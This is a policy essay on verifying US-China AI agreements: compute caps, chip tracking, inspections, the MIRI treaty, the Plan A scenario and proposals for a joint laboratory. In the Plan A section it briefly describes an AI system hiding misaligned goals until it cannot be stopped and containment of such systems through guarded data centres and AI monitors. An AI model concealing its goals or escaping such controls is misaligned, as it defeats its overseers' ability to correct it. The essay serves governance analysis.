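Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verifying any compute limit into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones as factories make them, and monitoring how owners use them.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Owners would have to report such groups, and governments could check their reports against manufacturers' sales records. Very large data centres also show up in satellite images and use as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors would visit suspicious sites, and governments could buy chips from owners who did not want to move them. Smuggling would make the chips harder to count, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

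A site with a thousand H100 chips could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in about 12 days. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a training run might use half of that in practice. A thousand chips would then perform 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the limit in a million seconds. At the price Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, the thousand chips would cost about $31 million.

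| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding groups of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column comes from an appendix to the treaty. Except for the very largest sites, each deadline falls at about the time a group of chips that size could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. Authorities that kept to the schedule would therefore find most sites before they could exceed the limit. But the treaty itself allows only 120 days to find and declare every group of more than 16 chips, which contradicts the appendix. The appendix's two-year schedule seems more realistic, since small groups are the hardest to find.

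Tracking new chips is easier because so few companies make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, somewhat as American inspectors at Votkinsk checked missiles at the factory gate. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty.

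Inspectors would then have to tell whether a data centre was training new models or only running existing ones. They would have continuous access to the building and could install cameras and measure the electricity and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could prevent training while allowing ordinary use. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

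The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already monitors sites this way. It has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether someone has opened a container.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI through chips and data centres, from those already usable to those that exist only as ideas. His ratings fit the three tasks as follows:

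| Task | Usable now | Needs more engineering | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Inspections, electricity monitoring | Registries that record where chips are | None rated |
| Tracking new chips | Trade data, export controls | Registries, software that checks a chip's location | Tamper-resistant location checks built into chips |
| Monitoring use | Inspections, cloud companies' records, software that recognises training | Recognition software that works on uncooperative owners | Tamper-resistant compute counters, cryptographic proofs of training, built-in off-switches |

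The usable verification methods depend mostly on people or on cooperative companies. One program recognised training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software on owners who try to fool it. H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so they would not be reliable if the owner wanted to cheat.

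The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips can already produce a signed report of the software they are running, but as of early 2026 this did not work across the thousands of chips in a frontier training run. One idea for shared control is a lock that would let a training run begin only after several governments had approved it, but no prototype exists.

Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and then another four years for enough new chips to replace the old ones. Even if work had started when he published this in April 2026, the hardware would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. He expects governments to be able to demand such hardware only while a few companies make the advanced chips. That period could end as early as 2032. Scher and colleagues expect development to take a further two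 to five years, but they think owners could then add the technology to existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

Ansari also thinks the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A state with specialist laboratories might tamper with some chips, but doing this to thousands would be much harder. If tampering left marks, inspectors could discover it, as they can with seals on nuclear containers.

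Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about known and new chips, since in the worst case owners could switch off the known ones and factories could stop making new ones. They worry most about hidden chips, because a smaller site leaves fewer traces and a government hiding one can try to remove those traces. The research group Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. If inspectors reliably tracked every new chip, they would need to find the hidden stock only once, at the start.

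Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only whether the methods work technically, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what either would do after finding a violation. They also noted that existing proposals contain many ideas for monitoring known data centres but fewer for finding secret ones.

Governments could begin with existing methods if they were prepared to send many inspectors and switch off whatever the inspectors could not check. That would be expensive, and in Gan's model, high monitoring costs can make a pause not worthwhile. Better tools would mainly make inspections cheaper and less intrusive, but they could not locate undeclared sites.

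### Checking without exposing secrets

Under the draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so a company training a medium-sized model would have to trust both governments with what inspectors saw. The inspectors could not take data away, and the technical body would record who had looked at it. The code would reveal few new ideas, since developers could use only methods on the approved list, but training data can include trade secrets, medical records and classified material.

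Military and intelligence agencies would object even more strongly. The treaty would let the technical body use more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at these agencies' sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might think this unfair. This arrangement could also weaken the treaty, because governments would most suspect each other of hiding programmes at military sites.

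Some researchers hope to use cryptography to avoid this conflict. Dong (2026), writing from China, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a developer could prove it had followed a rule without revealing its training data or its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. By Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, such a proof would remove a government's main reason for refusing inspections.

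Methods that prove a claim without revealing anything else are still too slow for frontier training runs, according to work Ansari reviews. Ansari also doubts that checks can ever be both perfectly private and perfectly certain. Even an excellent proof would cover only the chips a state had declared.

Narrower claims may be easier to prove. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples, such as the claim that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a developer is training with agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them. It is also asking companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one type of claim. If governments decide what to limit only after engineers have built the tools, the tools may check the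 wrong claims.

### Why the tools are a joint project

Chinese and Western researchers are already working on this together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by twelve authors from both sides. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. They discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

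- oversight-based verification
- proof-based verification
- infrastructure-based verification

The measures in the MIRI treaty fit these headings fairly well. Inspections and interviews with researchers are forms of oversight, a cryptographic record of a training run is a proof, and a chip that counts its own operations is part of the infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because inspectors can miss what a chip is doing, and a chip's count of its operations cannot reveal an undeclared building.

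Shih and colleagues do not propose a halt, and they say that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing. They also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. Such research would be joint construction, even if its results supported an agreement to abstain.

Neither government could rely on a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. Chinese officials would worry that an American-built monitor in their data centres was copying secrets or could shut down their chips, and American officials would worry that a Chinese-built one gave false readings. Engineers from both countries would have to design the device together, or at least examine every part of it and test it independently.

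The scheme in the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* would go further. It would need special monitoring hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could check private information without revealing it. The states would have to build or equip this centre together, and each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

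The work could begin before a treaty, just as the 1988 nuclear experiment took place before either country had ratified the limit. The MIRI treaty would put its technical body in charge of improving the tools, but Scher and colleagues want research to start well before the treaty takes effect. IFP recommends that the American government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with AI safety institutes develop the technical capacity together.

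Chinese or American engineers in this project could cheat by keeping quiet about a weakness they found in the shared device, in case their government wanted to use it later. This would be harder to notice than a missing payment. Each side would therefore need its own team trying to break the device, and both would benefit from publishing the design so that outsiders could look for flaws. Ansari notes that the designers of one proposed monitoring device recommend open designs for this reason.

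Neither country would lose much if the project failed before they signed a limit, because each would keep what its engineers had learned and neither would have slowed its own AI development. Cheating would become dangerous once a government relied on the device to judge whether its rival had stopped.

### Political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but believe this would change if leaders understood the danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from other technologies. But experts disagree about the probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. Leaders who accept the lower estimates will give more weight to the drawbacks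 of a halt, which Scher and colleagues admit would include the loss of useful AI, disruption in financial markets and the end of the American lead.

They also expect the objection that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by giving them a reason to monitor researchers and control computing. They reply that a race would be worse, since a handful of people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Otherwise, the surveillance would cause definite harm in order to prevent a much less certain one.

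Governments also lack the organisations to negotiate and run such a treaty. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the United States nor China yet has institutions suited to talks on AI safety, let alone verification.

Scher and colleagues therefore sketch a gradual route to the treaty, which they call hypothetical:

1. The two leaders issue a declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Their governments begin research on verification.
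2. The governments set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the methods for checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe while the ban continues.
6. Countries apply the results and develop superintelligence.

The planned incident channel resembles part of the second stage. But the White House's three points on AI from September 2026 include no promise about cyberattacks, no exchange of data centre locations and no joint research on verification. The two governments could take all these steps without limiting their AI development. The decisions in the third stage would require them to give up much more.

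Scher and colleagues want the ban to last as long as necessary, and they doubt that a pause of about five years, as in Plan A, would be enough. But an open-ended ban would require far more of governments, because leaders would have to accept it without knowing when work could resume, and their successors would have to keep to it through every crisis until then.

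## Proposals that combine a pause with joint work

The MIRI treaty would halt AI development until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, however long that took. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI development, expects such a halt to collapse before then. Under *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026, AI would advance under joint supervision, pause for about five years, and then advance again. Other researchers have proposed that states build the most advanced AI together in a single laboratory.

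### How Plan A would work

Plan A is written as a story that runs to 2040. The American government makes wise choices throughout, while other governments behave as its six writers think they really would. Without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and *A short summary of AI 2040* adds the initial halt:

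1. The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. Each declares its computing equipment, and all new training stops while they negotiate the rules.
2. Inspectors locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead inspectors to the others. The chips they find, and all new ones, go to data centres that both countries audit.
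3. In the early 2030s training resumes. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still build the models, but the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling, once AI systems match the best human experts.
5. Around 2040, if researchers are confident that the systems are safe, governments give them the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Work on superintelligence then restarts.

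Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare, which is optimistic compared with Ansari's timetable for tamper-resistant hardware. The monitoring would be cheap, though. In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the initial cost at less than $10 billion, after which monitoring would add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

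Companies would keep competing under Plan A. The joint part is the inspection system and a shared body of research that anyone could use.

### What open research adds to counting chips

Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do, and monitoring a data centre can show whether it is training a model, but neither shows whether the training method is dangerous. Plan A therefore separates the data centres that serve customers from those that do research. In the customer centres, slow connections between chips would make training very inefficient. In the research centres, companies would publish everything except the models' weights. Kokotajlo compared this in Axios' *First look* to letting outsiders check the companies' homework.

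The scheme would let governments write rules after seeing what researchers were doing. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, a website on national security law, the example of a company that begins training models to reason in a form humans cannot read. A compute cap alone would not prohibit this, but under the scheme scientists elsewhere would notice at once and could object before the method spread.

In Planned Obsolescence, a member of METR's staff described how far current practice is from open research. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the staff member compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. If the research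 were open, METR could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies' engineers could point out breaches of a loosely worded rule.

Openness would also narrow the gap between countries, since followers could copy the leaders' methods. The same METR employee notes that the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

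Companies would still keep the weights secret, because a hidden project could use a published model as its starting point and terrorists could strip out its safeguards. But a hidden project could also use the published methods. The MIRI treaty instead bans publishing research that makes training more efficient. One participant in the debate on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted similar restrictions, with Chinese officials permanently inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know the most efficient methods and could use them secretly. Kokotajlo objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe.

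The better approach depends on how soon someone finds a way to train dangerous AI on a small number of chips. Publishing methods does limited harm if large data centres remain necessary for decades, but otherwise Plan A would give everyone a way to train dangerous AI without them.

The plan's writers also hope that companies will invest less in new methods if they have to share them. This effect may be weak, because researchers like to publish and companies still benefit from being first with an idea. Romeo Dean, another of the writers, has conceded that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulators.

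### Why safety work goes on during the pause

Plan A would pause AI development when systems reach the level of top human experts, because such systems could themselves do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably fail to solve this problem even in ten years, but that a billion expert-level systems thinking a hundred times as fast as people might solve it in a few.

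He expects it to take years because an AI system that knows its goals are wrong may hide this until nobody can stop it. Researchers therefore cannot simply try a method and see whether it fails. They may also have to abandon several training runs and start again with a different design.

Governments would also have to keep the expert-level systems under control before knowing whether they were aligned. The systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so under the plan no one builds one until the research is done.

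Governments could instead stop all development and let human scientists take their time. The plan's writers reject this mainly because they expect any treaty to break down, as the American-Russian nuclear limits did after about three decades. A longer pause also gives a hidden project more time. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start.

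By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a tenth of the compute makes research about three times slower. A hidden project with 1% of the world's compute would therefore need about nine years to make the progress that the rest of the world could make in one. This is close to the group's own conclusion that such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive. It also explains why the plan raises capability more by adding chips than by improving methods, which can leak to a hidden project.

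Gan finds that matched safety research can lengthen a pause, which supports the general idea of combining a pause with joint work, although his model also suggests that a five-year pause would need cheap monitoring. Plan A would allow the pause to continue if alignment remained unsolved in 2040.

Nate Soares of MIRI fears that people working with AI systems on alignment would settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks Plan A is most likely to succeed by producing evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. Kokotajlo estimates an 18% chance that governments adopt Plan A and, if they do, still about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

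### Objections from people who want faster development

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects replies from many critics who do not think superintelligence is near. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked how a pause in 2023 could have helped anyone learn to make Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe. He argued that companies have made progress on safety while improving their models, and that customers want products that behave well.

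Larsen answered that Tabarrok had misread the plan, which would have AI scale up quickly to the level of top experts before any long pause. In the plan's scenario, this makes the economy grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and governments later have to hold it to one doubling a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But this answer is convincing only to people who accept the forecast. Someone who expects AI to add a percentage point to growth would see a plan to put the world's computers under inspection for very little in return.

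Tabarrok's point about 2023 is somewhat persuasive, since researchers can study a dangerous behaviour more easily once a model shows it. Plan A partly reflects this by pausing late, when there are capable systems to study.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objected that the controls violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calculates that little privacy would remain if the whole economy ran on AI. The plan guarantees that nobody stores customers' requests for only 100,000 of the world's H100-equivalent chips, and it allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that guarantee. Monitoring equipment in the data centres without the guarantee would make it easy for a government to read what people asked.

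Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled the best AI, and that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private. That concession is useful, but it leaves open who would stop a government from dropping the privacy rules once the equipment was in place.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the two camps really disagree about how fast AI will advance. He would oppose the plan if he were sure AI was an ordinary technology, and would lean towards it if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have often ignored warnings they had promised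 to heed.

### Doubts about enforcement

During a deal that limits methods but not chips, the world would accumulate far more compute than it had at the start. Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder" in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the agreement collapsed, both countries could use it to race much faster than before. The extra compute would also shorten Gan's response window.

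Davidson expects compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo later suggested about three times. The table shows how long an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would last at those later dates.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | At five times faster per tenfold increase | At three times faster per tenfold increase |
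|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4½ days |

These figures probably overstate the speed because, as one of Davidson's readers pointed out, some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips a laboratory has. Even so, a government that needed a week to interpret a warning might be too late.

Plan A proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new centres in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly reach them. Each country would also hold switches that could disable the other's chips. If the deal broke down, both sides would return to roughly the compute they started with.

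Davidson doubts that a leader would press the switch. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to strike first, but Plan A needs a country that discovers a breach to destroy its rival's data centres while knowing that it will lose its own. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because punishing an American breach would reduce its compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. After mutual destruction they would fall back on old stocks, of which China holds 8% and the United States 80%.

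Kokotajlo describes the switches as a last resort that makes the deal safer but isn't essential to it. He argues that if the countries stopped trusting each other, they might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and using the switches would be less likely to start a world war. This is a fair reason to have them, but it doesn't answer Davidson's objection that a country may do nothing.

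Davidson suggests limiting chips and letting methods improve slowly. The AI Futures Project lists a similar version among its topics for further research and accepts that it would be easier to enforce. Some readers went further and proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo's group thought this could be as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many.

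*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a gap earlier in the process, since the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make models learn while in use. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. A government would want to know how disputes would be settled before giving its rival a switch that could wreck its economy. Radar can also detect a missile launch, whereas identifying a dangerous training method depends on experts who may disagree. *What Plan A cannot verify* makes the same point about chips, since someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the records is a mistake or a sign of a secret programme.

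Kokotajlo replied that even an unstructured arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better one. He is less sure of the politics. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, although in the scenario almost nothing important happens until the two countries have a deal. China may also feel less need for a deal than the plan assumes, because it could catch up in AI on its own. In that case, he argues, the Americans would have more reason to want a deal.

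### Proposals for a single laboratory

The idea of a "CERN for AI" predates the current race. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called in *The New York Times* for an international research effort modelled on the physics laboratory. He worried that scattered academic groups were too small and companies too commercial to make real progress, so he wanted another laboratory alongside them.

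By 2023 the proposals focused on the dangers of AI. Ian Hogarth, a British investor, suggested in the *Financial Times* that governments confine work on the most powerful AI to one secure facility and make it illegal elsewhere. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

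Governments adopted parts of these ideas but not the central one, a joint laboratory that would take over from private companies. Britain put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, which tests companies' models. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for large shared data centres to a CERN for AI. The plan would give European firms and scientists access to chips without bringing them into one laboratory. As of December 2026, no group of governments has set up a laboratory to replace private companies, which still train the most capable models.

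Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places a joint laboratory at the end of a longer process. His four institutions depend on one another:

- National laws would require companies to report large training runs and submit to audits.
- An international agency would check that countries enforced these laws.
- Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed the agency's checks could import advanced chips.
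- The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a partnership with companies.

Belfield thought controlling AI through chips was feasible because so few firms make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled item used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also expected the cost of training to push governments to work together. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. He noted that his proposals would be far less compelling if developers found much cheaper training methods.

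The policies and institutions that Belfield wanted to build on have not developed as he hoped. President Trump revoked the American reporting rules in January 2025, the network of institutes that Belfield wanted to turn into an inspectorate now works on the science of testing, and American chip controls remain a tool against China.

### Why limits on AI cost more than limits on weapons

Belfield's laboratory would belong to the United States and its allies. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the United States and China to share one. They argue that a country that agrees to build fewer missiles gains something besides safety, because it can spend the money on housing or schools, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI loses a technology that could cure diseases and raise incomes as well as win wars. They conclude that disarmament in AI is a "nonstarter".

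The argument that restraint sacrifices civilian value is strongest against a complete halt. Under a limit on training, developers could still use their chips to run existing models for customers, so the resources would keep much of their civilian value. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would change the economy about as much as the internet did. The loss of civilian value would still be much larger than with missile limits, and it would grow if the training limit held for decades. Plan A addresses this loss by pausing only after AI can do most skilled work.

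Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing to abstaining because an AI model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gave its best model to the other, neither would have an advantage. But a country could share a second-rate model and keep a better one secret, so they propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else. They imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek merging, with funding from both governments, to make one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would each get about half of the computing power for running it.

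### When the laboratory has to be the only one

A joint AI laboratory that studied testing methods, or built models less capable than the companies' best, could operate alongside other laboratories, as CERN does. Its partners would need only to check one another's contributions. But it would not change the AI race between countries, because each could use the results and continue its own programme.

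The consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would work only if nobody else was training advanced AI. Each member would have to stop its own companies and believe that the others had stopped theirs. The proposal is therefore mutual restraint plus a joint laboratory, and it needs the same search for hidden chips as the MIRI treaty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls verification "indispensable" once an agreement includes this kind of restraint.

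Belfield's partnership would move from one type to the other. It would start as a pilot alongside the companies' own projects, grow if it went well, and later absorb the remaining company projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Allies could rely on the early stages without inspecting each other much. After the merger, each ally would depend on the joint laboratory, while China, still outside the partnership, could be building a rival.

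Goldstein and Salib's proposal does not ban other projects, but its joint laboratory has to be the best in the world. The question they raise about sharing models therefore applies to the laboratory as well, because nothing in the design would reveal whether one partner was secretly building a better model. Committing both countries' money and scientists to the joint project would make a secret rival harder to staff, and a sudden absence of top researchers might expose it. But a secret project would start with everything the joint laboratory knew and need only a modest improvement to get ahead, whereas a secret project during a pause would have to make the advance by itself. Dividing computing power equally would also require each country to know how many chips the other had.

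A single laboratory would make some of the checking easier. Partners could see its work from inside, and if all permitted frontier training took place there, a large training run anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose. Unlike under Plan A, inspectors would not have to judge each company's methods. They would still have to watch the many data centres that serve customers and find any undeclared ones.

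### Leaks, power and speed

Putting the best AI in one place gives thieves a single target. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND study that defines five levels of security. No AI company then met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and only the highest levels would protect against a determined state. A joint laboratory run by rivals would employ people loyal to each. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two partners, because the project is meant to let both keep up, but a leak to a third country or a criminal group would spread the world's most capable model. Plan A leaves less to steal because the methods are already public and only the weights need guarding.

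If the partnership broke up, the host could not keep the model for itself, because each country would already have a copy, but it could still seize the chips. Each would also leave with the other's best ideas, and a new race would begin with the two much closer together.

Concentrated power is a harder problem. Kokotajlo warns that even several companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if one government can take them over, so Plan A tries to bring companies in many countries up to the frontier. A joint American-Chinese laboratory would be safer than a national one in this respect, because each government could object to what the other wanted. But the rest of the world would depend on two governments that might agree to keep the benefits for themselves.

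The danger inside a national project has received more attention. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the American government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct supplies for national defence, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this. If the government did it, she wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block each new training run. She also wants plans for dealing with officials who try to use the AI to seize power. An international laboratory would need a similar board, whose members would answer to governments that distrusted one another.

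Pooling talent and money could also make AI advance faster. Goldstein and Salib present this as a benefit, since the joint laboratory they propose would have the best researchers from both countries and the largest stock of compute. They also argue that the partners would be more careful because neither would fear losing the race. That may be true, but their proposal sets no limit on the models' capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national project stop at fixed checkpoints until its staff can show that continuing is safe. A joint laboratory could adopt the same rule, but each partner would hesitate to stop unless it was sure the other had no separate project.

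## Which AI safety goals suit which kind of agreement

A joint AI laboratory that had to be the only one in the world would need both kinds of cooperation at once. Most safety goals are smaller, and a government deciding how to pursue one of them can ask four questions:

- Does the goal call for making something or for not doing something? CERN's members built a laboratory, while parties to the Biological Weapons Convention only promised to abstain.
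- Would the other states notice a breach? ITER's partners saw at once that the American contribution for 2008 was missing, but the main Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for 14 years.
- How much could a violator gain before the others found out? The United States got no lead from skipping a joint test of AI agents in 2025, but a secret training run during a pause might give it one.
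- Does the work itself spread dangerous abilities or secrets? Fusion research gave ITER's members little to use against each other. Tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon are much more sensitive.

Governments have to judge how visible a breach would be together with how much the violator would gain from it. A hidden breach does little harm if the violator gains nothing, which is why the United States and China could promise human control over nuclear weapons without inspections. A breach that brings a large gain is tolerable if the other parties can see it in time to respond, as they could under the battleship limits of the 1920s.

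| Goal | Make or avoid? | Would others notice a breach? | Gain from a hidden breach | Does the work spread abilities or secrets? | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Make | Usually, because results are missing | Small | Yes for weapons and hacking, otherwise little | Joint construction, with sensitive tests among allies |
| Safety research | Make | Partly, since a partner can hold back its best work | Usually small | Sometimes, because safer models can also be more useful | Joint construction on selected topics |
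| Incident warnings | Make | Often not, if the accident stays inside a laboratory | Small | A little, because a report shows what a model can do | Joint construction |
| Common standards | Make, then avoid breaking them | Depends on what the standard requires | Depends on how much it slows developers | Little | Joint construction, then restraint |
| Protection of model weights | Both | Often late or not at all | Large, since a thief gets a finished model | Yes, because details of security reveal weak points | Shared standards that each state enforces |
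| Bans on particular uses | Avoid | Rarely, for military uses | Small for nuclear launches, large for drones | Inspections may expose military secrets | Restraint, without inspections if the gain is small |
| Compute caps | Avoid | Usually for large sites, rarely for small ones | Large | Inspections may | Restraint with inspections |
| General pause | Avoid | Rarely, for research that needs few chips | Possibly decisive | Inspections may, even more than under a cap | Restraint with inspections and joint work on verification |

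Bans on particular uses vary more than any other group. Each side would suspect the other of cheating on a ban on autonomous drones, but no government gains a strategic advantage from AI-generated images of child abuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the science of preventing such images as comparatively mature. The main obstacle is getting companies to adopt the same safeguards. States can work on that together and leave enforcement to their own police.

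### How the size of a cap affects checking

A high compute cap is easier to check than a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100 chips, if nobody tries to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

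If each chip manages 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a hidden site would need this long to exceed caps of different sizes:

| Chips at the hidden site | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Any unconcealed site that could exceed 10²⁷ operations in under three years would therefore probably be visible from space. But a state that planned to cheat would try to conceal its site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed even the highest cap within four months.

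A building with 1,000 chips and ordinary cooling units would be enough to exceed the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The estimate that satellites can find sites of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

### What rivals can work on together

Bucknall and colleagues examined the dangers of the joint work itself. They asked whether cooperating with a rival would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They then rated four areas of technical research:

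| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

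Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what all sides already know and can leave out anything that touches on national security.

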